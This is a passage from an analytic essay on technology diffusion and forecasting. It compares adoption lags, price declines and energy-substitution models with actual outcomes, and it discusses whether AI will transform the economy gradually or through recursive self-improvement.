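A lag also depends on the year researchers choose as the date of invention. For solar power, Fink and colleagues chose 1954, when Bell Labs made the silicon cell. For 4G they chose 2009, when customers in Norway could first buy the service, so its lag excludes the years of development. The decline in lags would be less steep if both dates marked the same stage.

The choice of invention date can greatly change the estimated lag, as electric cars show. Fink and colleagues date them from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years and so an arrival in 2010. Their data on electric cars also begin in 2010, and the lag hardly varies between countries, so the estimate may reflect little more than when the records start. Electric cars were on sale in the 1890s, and counting from then would give a lag of well over a century. For the internet,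 they count from 1983, when its present communication rules came into use. Counting from 1969, when its forerunner Arpanet began, would raise the average lag from 6 years to 20.

A different problem is that Fink and colleagues treat 2G, 3G and 4G mobile phones as three inventions, although each improved an existing network. If they had also divided steamships into paddle steamers, screw steamers and turbine ships, the later types would probably have had much shorter lags too. 4G's lag is 38 years if it is measured from the first call on a portable phone in 1973.

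### Existing networks

Much of the real difference in speed probably comes from infrastructure. Just as new locomotives could run on existing track, an app can use phones and networks that people already have. WIPO similarly contrasts AI chatbots, which use the existing internet, with electric cars, which need charging stations.

Some recent technologies have spread slowly. WIPO reports that direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took six decades to reach 1% of its market, and solar panels took more than fifty years to gain a significant share. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because breeders must adapt them to local soils and pests. Simpler rules can speed up adoption. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South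 Africa, where approval was simpler.

The data therefore support a claim of faster spread mainly for technologies that run on existing networks. These now reach new countries very quickly, and more inventions are of this kind than in the past. The spread of technologies that need new equipment in every place has sped up much less.

### How widely people use AI

AI chatbots are an extreme case of a technology that uses existing networks. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, while the telegraph and the car took about four decades. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of chatbot traffic at launch but about 25% a month later.

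The comparison with the telegraph measures AI's lag from a very late date. ChatGPT is based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Measured from then, the lag would be about five years. If AI dates from the perceptron, an early neural network of 1958, the lag is 64 years, longer than the car's. But whichever date is used, ChatGPT spread between countries almost instantly after its release.

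Use within countries has also grown fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at nearly 53% and finds that it reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found a similar level in the United States, where the share of adults under 65 using it rose from about 45% in August 2024 to 55% a year later. Personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after IBM launched its first one, though a computer then cost well over $1,000 and chatbots have free versions.

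That rise from 45% to 55% implies a turnover time of about 11 years if everyone eventually uses generative AI, or about 6 years if use levels off at 70%. The 11-year estimate is close to the 12 years that cars took to replace horses in American towns, so AI's spread is fast but not unprecedented.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with who is surveyed and what they are asked. In autumn 2025, about 10% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. In the same year, 88% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said that their organisation used it in at least one part of the business. McKinsey's respondents tend to work for larger organisations, while most businesses in the Census Bureau's survey are small. McKinsey's question was also broader, so respondents could answer yes if a single team used a chatbot.

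People use generative AI less intensively than these adoption figures suggest. More than half of American adults used it in August 2025, but Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that Americans used it for only 5.7% of their working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that near-daily use has since more than doubled. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 17% of biology preprints now acknowledge help from a language model.

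Hours of use are becoming a less reliable measure as AI agents take on longer tasks, because an agent can work all night while its user sleeps. A survey of workers' hours would miss most of what agents do. Epoch's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running, if they run on cheap models.

### The falling price of AI

AI is also getting cheaper at an unusual rate. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch study of what it costs to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. They calculate that this is 4 times as fast as DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These multiples compare exponential rates of decline, and they are easier to understand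 as halving times:

| Technology | Period measured | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, for a given score | 2023–2026 | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | Just over 20 years | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity | Century to 1973 | 5% | 15 years |

Gaslight in Britain became about 68 times cheaper between 1830 and 1920. At Epoch's rate, AI does the same in about 20 months.

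In the best-known example, the price fell much faster than average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, which fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or roughly 80-fold a year. The price of a given score seems to drop fastest at first. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report on the study, says the decline slowed from 66% a quarter to 32% after two years. That is a change from about 75-fold a year to just under 5-fold, which is still faster than the long-run rate for any other technology in the table.

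Other researchers have also found large falls, but of different sizes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier study that found 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to older technologies. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch tracked AI only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years, while the other series cover decades that include slow periods. DNA sequencing also had a fast period, when the cost per human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to $29,000 three years later, or roughly 6-fold a year. AI is still faster, but by much less than the table suggests.

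Epoch's figure is also for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Customers often pay for a newer and better one instead, so their bills can rise while the price of any given ability falls sharply.

The effect of lower prices on the spread of AI depends on whether price was what held people back. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would have paid $6 a day at the January 2025 price and less than a cent now, but many such users already had free access. For a company whose agents ask 10,000 questions a day, the daily cost would have fallen from $3,000 to $4, which makes many new uses affordable. The gain in output may still be much smaller than the saving, because other tasks limit what cheap AI can add.

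## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Many forecasts based on records like these are now old enough to check. Henry Adams's doublings and the nuclear forecasts of the 1970s were both far too high. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic made a more careful attempt at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna. They tried to predict the world's whole energy mix from two numbers per fuel.

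### The Fisher–Pry model

They started from a model that John Fisher and Robert Pry, of General Electric, had published in the early 1970s. It covers one product replacing another. If f is the new product's share of the market, then

f / (1 − f) = exp(αt + β)

where t is time, and α and β are constants that the forecaster estimates from past shares. The left side is the ratio of new to old. This is the logistic curve again, with a final share of 100%, so ln(f / (1 − f)) rises along a straight line with slope α.

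The line is straight whenever the ratio of new to old grows at a constant rate. Suppose sales of the new product rise by 12% a year and sales of the old one fall by 3%. The ratio then grows by about 15.5% a year and takes 31 years to go from 1:9 to 9:1. Fisher and Pry thought that once a new product had gained a few percent of a market, it would take the rest along the same line.

Two points are enough to draw a straight line, so the model can make a forecast from very little data. A product with 2% of its market in 1950 and 5% in 1960 would be forecast to reach half in 1991. But if its share in 1960 was really 6%, the forecast date becomes 1984.

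Energy markets usually have more than two competitors. To model them, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, let every source except one grow or decline along its own straight line. The exception is the oldest source still gaining share, which gets whatever the others leave. Suppose that over two equal periods coal falls from 40% to 22% and then 11%, while gas rises from 10% to 22% and then 42%. Oil gets the remainder, which rises from 50% to 56% and then falls to 47%. Oil peaks when gas starts gaining more share than coal loses, so the model needs no separate explanation for the peak. Once oil's decline is nearly straight, oil gets its own line and gas becomes the exception.

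### A schedule, a will and a clock

The model fit past data very well, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the energy system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". They tried the model on about 300 cases, from the whole world down to single countries' power stations. World data from 1860 to 1974 lay close to the model's lines, with each new source taking about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market. Two world wars and a depression pushed the data off these lines only briefly.

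They also ran a back-test, which is a better reason for confidence than a good fit. Using only data from 1900 to 1920, they projected each energy source's market share to the 1970s. Most of the projections were close to the actual shares. The largest error, for natural gas, was about 7 percentage points, which they thought small for a fifty-year forecast that began from a share of 2%. But gas had only about a fifth of the market by 1970, so the error was roughly a third of its actual share. The test was also less independent than it looks, because they already knew what had happened after 1920 when they worked out the model's rules.

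The 300 cases are also weaker evidence than 300 independent cases would be, because many of them describe the same few changes, such as the move from coal to oil, in different countries or parts of the energy industry. For the world as a whole, there were only about three substitutions to learn from.

### The energy mix of 2000

Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's forecast for the end of the century with the outcome.

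| Source | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | About 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | About 25% |
| Coal | 10% | About 25% |

The model's substitution rate can be used to convert these errors into years. A source that takes 100 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the world's energy has a logistic slope of about 0.046 a year. At that rate, gas was 26 years behind the forecast in 2000, and coal's decline was about 24 years behind. If the substitution had only been delayed, gas would have reached half of the world's energy by the mid-2020s. It still supplies about a quarter, so the substitution seems to have stopped.

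In 1979 Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany's energy supply by 2000, and wondered whether cars would run on methanol or hydrogen. In 2000 oil was still Germany's largest source of energy. Their figure for nuclear power, 6% of the world's energy in 2000, was about right, but it was a deliberately cautious assumption, because nuclear power was too new for them to estimate how fast its share would grow.

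### Why the lines went flat

According to Smil, as reported by Devezas and colleagues, the forecast failed because events after 1973 reshaped the whole energy system. Coal recovered around the world, nuclear power stalled, the Soviet Union collapsed and Japan's growth faded. In *Nuclear energy and its future*, Marchetti (1992) put more weight on laws that kept natural gas out of power stations. Governments were relaxing those laws, so he expected gas to surge during the 1990s, coal use to fall drastically and nuclear construction to restart on a grand scale. Gas-fired power stations did spread, but his other two predictions failed and gas gained little of the world market. The laws can therefore explain only part of the forecast's error.

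Slower growth in demand probably mattered too. Many well-known forecasts made between 1960 and 1979 overestimated American energy use in 2000 by at least 40–50%. As with nuclear power, slower growth meant companies needed less new equipment, so the old sources kept their share for longer.

Growth in Asia affects coal's share of world energy even if no country changes its mix of fuels. Suppose coal supplies 20% of energy in rich countries and 70% in China. If China uses a tenth of the world's energy and rich countries use the rest, coal's world share is 25%. If China grows until it uses a quarter, coal's share rises to 32.5%, although neither place has switched to coal. Marchetti's model leaves out this effect because it treats the world as a single market. The effect matters more for the years after 2000, when China's growth was fastest, than for the original forecast error.

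These explanations are all plausible, but they are hard to reconcile with the model's main claim that politics and economic shocks make no lasting difference to the trend. If laws about power stations or a change in the growth of demand can halt the trend for decades, a forecaster needs to predict those first.

### Counting efficiency as a fuel

Devezas and colleagues tried to rescue the model by adding efficiency as a competitor, which Marchetti had missed. They argued that after the oil shocks people replaced fuel with efficiency, for example by buying better windows. They also counted oil and gas as a single source.

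The adjustment compares actual energy use with what the same economic output would have needed at 1960 efficiency. If output per unit of energy has risen by a factor of r, the adjustment divides each fossil fuel's share by r and credits the rest to efficiency. For example, if r is 1.5, a fuel with 45% of the market gets 30%, and efficiency gets the other 15%. World output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. The adjustment turns the flat lines into a decline for fossil fuels and a rise for efficiency, much like the earlier substitutions.

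The correction would produce this decline even if nobody changed fuels. If fossil fuels kept the same share of real energy use while r rose by 2% a year, their adjusted share would fall by about 2% a year. Devezas and colleagues assumed almost exactly that for the years to 2020. The adjusted graph therefore mainly shows that the economy was growing faster than energy use.

Their forecasts can still be tested, because they gave dates. One version, fitted to the adjusted data, had nuclear power and renewables reaching 30% of the mix in 2014 and 40% in 2030, or about 35% in 2022. In reality, fossil fuels still supplied 82% of the world's energy in 2022, leaving 18% for everything else. But the forecast refers to adjusted shares. If r was 1.45 in 2000 and then rose by 2% a year, as they expected, it reached 2.24 in 2022. Dividing the fossil share by 2.24 and rescaling the total to 100% gives

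18 / (18 + 82/2.24) ≈ 33%

which is close to the forecast. The same forecast is thus nearly right in adjusted shares and wrong by a factor of two in the energy that people actually used. Without the adjustment, their method put the 30% mark at 2034, which may well turn out to be nearer the truth.

The adjusted model can still be falsified, but its new prediction is much less useful. Someone deciding whether to build a gas pipeline needs to know how much gas people will burn, which the adjusted share doesn't show. The choices to start from 1960 and to correct only fossil fuels also came after the original forecast had failed.

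In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis objects to the efficiency correction because it depends on unreliable estimates of world output. He instead groups coal with oil, since both pollute heavily, and gets straight lines from 1965 onwards for most sources. Devezas and colleagues had grouped oil with gas because companies extract and transport them in similar ways. Five energy sources can be grouped in 52 ways, so it is not surprising that Modis and Devezas's team found different groupings that each fit well.

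Modis's version has made one good forecast. Using data up to 2020, he projected that solar power would supply 26 exajoules in 2025, measured as the fuel that ordinary power stations would have burned to generate the same electricity. Actual output more than tripled in five years to 2,783 terawatt-hours, or about 25 exajoules by that measure. He also projected that solar would supply 26% of the world's energy in 2050, but he based this on trends from only nine years of data, less than half of the twenty that Marchetti and Nakicenovic recommended.

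### The internet's ceiling

Modis's forecasts for the internet were less accurate. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he found that growth was slowing everywhere, with 68% of people online in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere. He concluded that the boom was over and that the rest of the world would have to wait a couple of decades for significant growth. In the 2012 chapter that argued against a technological singularity, he put the ceiling at 72% in the United States and about 67% in Europe. He expected the rest of the world to rise from 18% to a temporary ceiling of 33% in ten years.

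According to Reuters' *Almost half the world will be online by end of 2016* (2016), about 80% of people in developed countries and 40% in developing ones were using the internet by the end of that year. Modis's "rest of the world" also included rich countries such as Japan and South Korea, so its figure was higher than the one for developing countries. More than 90% of Americans and about three-quarters of people worldwide are now online.

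The American forecast is the more instructive failure because it was made so late in the adoption curve. If the predicted ceiling of 72% had been right, growth would have been 94% complete, since 68% of people were already online. The data were good, but the slowdown they showed was in the spread of home computers. Smartphones and cheaper mobile connections then brought in people who had never wanted a computer.

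### How early a ceiling can be estimated

Even with good data, it is very hard to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling before the curve reaches its midpoint. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth constant k of 0.2 a year can at first look much like one with a ceiling of 1,000 and a k of 0.193.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
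| 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 23 | 50 | 78 |
| 35 | 92 | 460 |

In the first twelve years the curves differ by at most about 2.4%. A forecaster in year 12 whose data contain errors of a few percent cannot tell which curve is right, although one ceiling is ten times the other. The difference is obvious by year 23, when the lower curve has reached half its ceiling.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data contain information about what drives growth but almost none about what will eventually slow it. On some S-shaped curves, growth is exactly exponential until halfway, so even perfect data from the first half would not help forecast the slowdown. This could happen if the first buyers are enthusiasts who would buy the product at almost any price, because their behaviour is weak evidence of how many other people will want it.

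The errors also tend to be underestimates. Sandberg and colleagues find that fitted curves usually place the midpoint close to the date of the forecast, which on a logistic curve puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, also reports that fitted curves often set the ceiling too low, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. One study from July 2020 used an S-curve to predict 14.12 million coronavirus infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

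Estimates get better once most of the growth is over, provided the curve keeps its shape. Modis thinks world energy use had reached 62% of its ceiling in 2020, and he gives an uncertainty of ±14% for that ceiling. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) gives ±2.8% for the total amount of American oil that traditional methods will ever produce, a curve that is 85% complete. Marchetti's 1992 estimate for American nuclear power was also good. He calculated that two waves of construction would total 110 gigawatts when 102 were already connected, and the United States has added very little since.

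These margins assume that growth is logistic and that no new phase of growth will start. The oil estimate stays accurate because it excludes oil from newer methods such as fracking. Total American oil production peaked in 1970, about when the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in 1956, but fracking later raised it well above that peak. Hubbert also forecast that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, which was wrong.

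### Back-tests of cost trends

Forecasts of cost have a better record, partly because they don't require anyone to guess a ceiling. Two simple rules compete. Moore's law, in its general form, says that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer of the 1930s, says that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

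cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is everything produced so far, and B and w are constants.

Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the early part of a cost series and used it to predict the rest. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind because production usually grows exponentially. If x grows at a continuous rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall at a constant rate w·g, as Moore's law does. For example, if each doubling cuts cost by 20% and total production rises by 40% a year, cost falls by about 10% a year under either rule. The back-test therefore can't show whether building more of something makes it cheaper, which a government considering a subsidy would want to know.

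Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that never wear off. In the simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is

error = K·√(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true trend. In back-tests on 53 technologies, a slightly fuller version of the formula described the actual errors well.

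The table uses a cost that falls by 10% a year, with a K of 0.15 and 30 years of data. These values are roughly right for solar panels up to the early 2010s.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (share of today's cost) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 29–120% |
| 10 | 35% | 12–102% |
| 20 | 12% | 2–66% |

The range of possible costs gets much wider over time, but a fall becomes more certain. The cost could easily be higher than today after five years, but it will almost certainly be lower after twenty. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way, so the true ranges are somewhat wider than these.

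The tests are skewed toward technologies that got cheaper, because long cost records mostly exist for technologies that people kept making. Reactor costs rose in France and the United States, so a falling trend isn't guaranteed. The method also can't forecast costs for a technology that has no cost record yet.

### Solar power

Experts ignored the trend in solar costs and underestimated how fast they would fall. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, costs fell by about 80%, while the average projection implied a fall of 23%. Extending the earlier trend of about 10% a year would have given a closer estimate of 65%.

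Forecasts of solar installations were even less accurate. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, the International Energy Agency expected 244 by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate was about 40%. The agency kept forecasting that annual installations would hardly increase. It had also underestimated nuclear power in 2000.

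Extending the growth rate is not necessarily safe, because growth of 40% a year must slow at some point and a cost trend does not show when. Cherp and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, studied countries where growth had already stopped accelerating. At its fastest, solar typically gained 0.6% of a country's total electricity supply a year and onshore wind 0.8%. For solar, half of the countries were between 0.4% and 0.9%. A world total should normally grow more slowly than its fastest countries, so these figures suggested that many climate scenarios were too optimistic.

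The solar figure soon looked too low. World solar output rose by roughly 650 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 2% of all electricity, more than three times the typical national maximum. Wind has grown by less than 1% of world electricity a year, in line with the national records. The two differ probably because most of the solar records came from years when panels cost far more than they do now. National experience is a sensible guide to obstacles such as planning rules and crowded grids, but it doesn't reflect the steep fall in panel prices since then.

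Cost trends are useful for forecasting costs a decade or two ahead, if the forecaster gives a range. They don't predict how quickly people will buy the cheaper product or what share of the market it will eventually take.

### Forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

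| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
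| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The researchers' answer about mathematics came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

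Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected that the progress needed to raise a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% only to 12%, when it would raise it to about 20%. A Fisher–Pry plot would have shown this, because a rise from 2% to 4% increases ln(f/(1 − f)) by 0.71, and adding 0.71 at 10% gives 18.5%.

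On the same plot, Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 implies a rise from 10% to 90% in about four years. The actual rise, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, implies about one year. Uncertainty about the ceiling ruined the internet forecast, but a test has a known ceiling of 100%, and this forecast was still too slow by a factor of about four.

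Eighteen months is a short period, and the questions overlap heavily. Better models raise scores on every test at once, so the misses on mathematics, programming and task length are closer to one error than three. Some bold forecasts were too high. Overall progress has run at 70–90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

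Forecasters made their largest errors about what AI could do and smaller ones about how much people would use it. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

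## Arguments for and against applying the record to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's effects on output and jobs to lag well behind its abilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, however quickly the technology improves. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, and Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Their critics think AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that make electricity a poor guide. More data on steam engines or tractors can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether AI is comparable to those technologies.

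### The case for treating AI like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then change how they work to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research shortens only the first. If invention takes 10 years and the other stages take 30, doubling the speed of research cuts the total from 40 years to 35, and even instant research would cut it only to 30.

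Safety is one of the limits. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Testing can also miss serious faults. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the disease.

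Organisations are also slow because much of what they know is not written down, so an AI product often has to be adapted to each workplace. Privacy rules can stop firms from pooling what they learn. Some knowledge requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which governments will not allow to move as fast as software.

The essay's evidence on use is now rather old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year.

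The thinking models are a poor example of slow change, though. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply without people having to learn anything. Some barriers to adoption are evidently habits or bad menus, which a company can fix in one update. Others, like the old factory buildings that delayed electric motors, take longer to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

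### The case against the comparison

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects alone do not make AI comparable to past technologies. This is correct, since even very fast exponential growth looks gradual at first. Critics still need a reason to expect the later stages to be different, and they have several.

AI runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have, which is why chatbots reached nearly every country within days. It is also cheap to copy. Every electrified factory needed its own motors and trained managers, but a company with one AI system that can do a job can run thousands of copies if it has enough chips and electricity. Firms might not need to reorganise much to use a system that could fully replace a remote worker, because they already know how to hire remote workers.

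Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a copied system still has to learn how each organisation works. This is a good answer for now. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who expects very rapid progress, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits the work they can do. The answer becomes much weaker if later models learn on the job as well as people do.

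The most important difference is that AI can do research, including research on AI. This is called recursive self-improvement when each improved system helps build a better one. Older technologies did this to some extent, since steam pumps drained the mines that supplied coal for steam engines, but people still had to design every engine. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives three pieces of evidence that AI is now doing much more:

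- METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier.
- Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.
- The heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of AI coding help a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

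The last figure measures how much researchers used AI, not how much they achieved with it. METR's finding is better evidence. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as a year before. Smith cautions that METR used private data and Anthropic's own measure of ability.

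Patel also points to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence of AI asking important new questions. Patel replies that AI companies need this ability less than mathematicians do. A mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true, but a company mainly wants to know which of many possible changes makes a model better, which it can often learn through persistent trial and error.

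This argument is strong for invention but weaker for the economy. A proof is complete once someone has checked it, but a new drug or a new way of running a hospital still takes years of work after the idea is finished.

### Whether research on AI feeds on itself

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research. Each doubling then takes

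2^β / 2 = 2^(β − 1)

times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5, the factor is about 0.71. A first doubling that takes one year is followed by shorter and shorter ones, and they all finish within 3.4 years. If β is 1.5, the factor is about 1.41, and ten doublings take 75 years. The speed-up is the same in both cases, so observing that AI makes research faster does not show which one applies.

The writer Ramez Naam argues, in a post that Smith summarises, that AI can so far automate only short parts of the research process. He also expects diminishing returns, with further progress needing exponentially more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which reduces the chance of an explosion. Fisher and Severini cite a study that found the same pattern across the economy, with research productivity halving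 about every 13 years.

Robin Hanson, whose growth modes were described earlier, doubts that the recent gains mean much. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* he suggests that the doubling at Anthropic could be a one-off jump, or that researchers have learned to score well on their own measures. He also notes that the gains are mostly in mathematics and coding, and that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI made them much more productive. But the pay data are ambiguous, because if AI replaced programmers instead of helping them, their total pay would fall however good AI became.

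Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on this argument. They say that most limits on AI come from laws, experiments and organisations, so a better technical design cannot remove them. Their opponents' best reply is that AI could also help reduce those limits, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or by preparing applications to regulators. AI could probably speed up much of this work, but it could not make a five-year clinical trial finish in a month.

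Both sides have moved a little. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed AI self-improvement and thought the field was nowhere close to it, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

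### Turning past cases into probabilities

A forecaster who can't decide which past technology AI most resembles could average over many. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did something like this in his 2021 *Report on Semi-informative Priors*. He estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He started from the fact that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success.

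In the simplest version, each year counts as one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/a, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (a + n + m − 1)

The past cases supply a. Davidson looked at groups such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He concluded that a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 was reasonable, with a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. By the end of 2020 there had been 65 years without success. The formula therefore gives these chances of AGI by the end of 2036:

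| First-year chance | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson got higher figures when he counted attempts by research or computing power instead of years, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was about 8%.

The method is useful because forecasters must state which cases they consider comparable and how much weight each gets. But it offers only a starting point, as Davidson made clear. Someone who repeated the central calculation at the end of 2026 would get a chance of less than 3% by 2036, because fewer years remain and the formula ignores everything AI has achieved since 2020. One of the comparisons, the rate at which mathematicians used to prove long-standing conjectures, also no longer applies, because AI itself now proves such conjectures.

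### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini think that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of history, and only partly because of technical facts. They call those who expect AGI to change society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long run, while weak ones make such predictions themselves but use different growth rates or models. In their account, anyone who takes a side has to answer three questions that science can't settle:

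- Can people build intelligence that isn't biological, and could they recognise it?
- Over what period does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation outpace the bottlenecks that slow it down, keep level with them or fall behind?

They conclude that transformationalists have more to prove, because they must argue that such intelligence is possible, that history follows a stable pattern over the long run and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They are also wary of the expert surveys that transformationalists cite. In one well-known set of polls, about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

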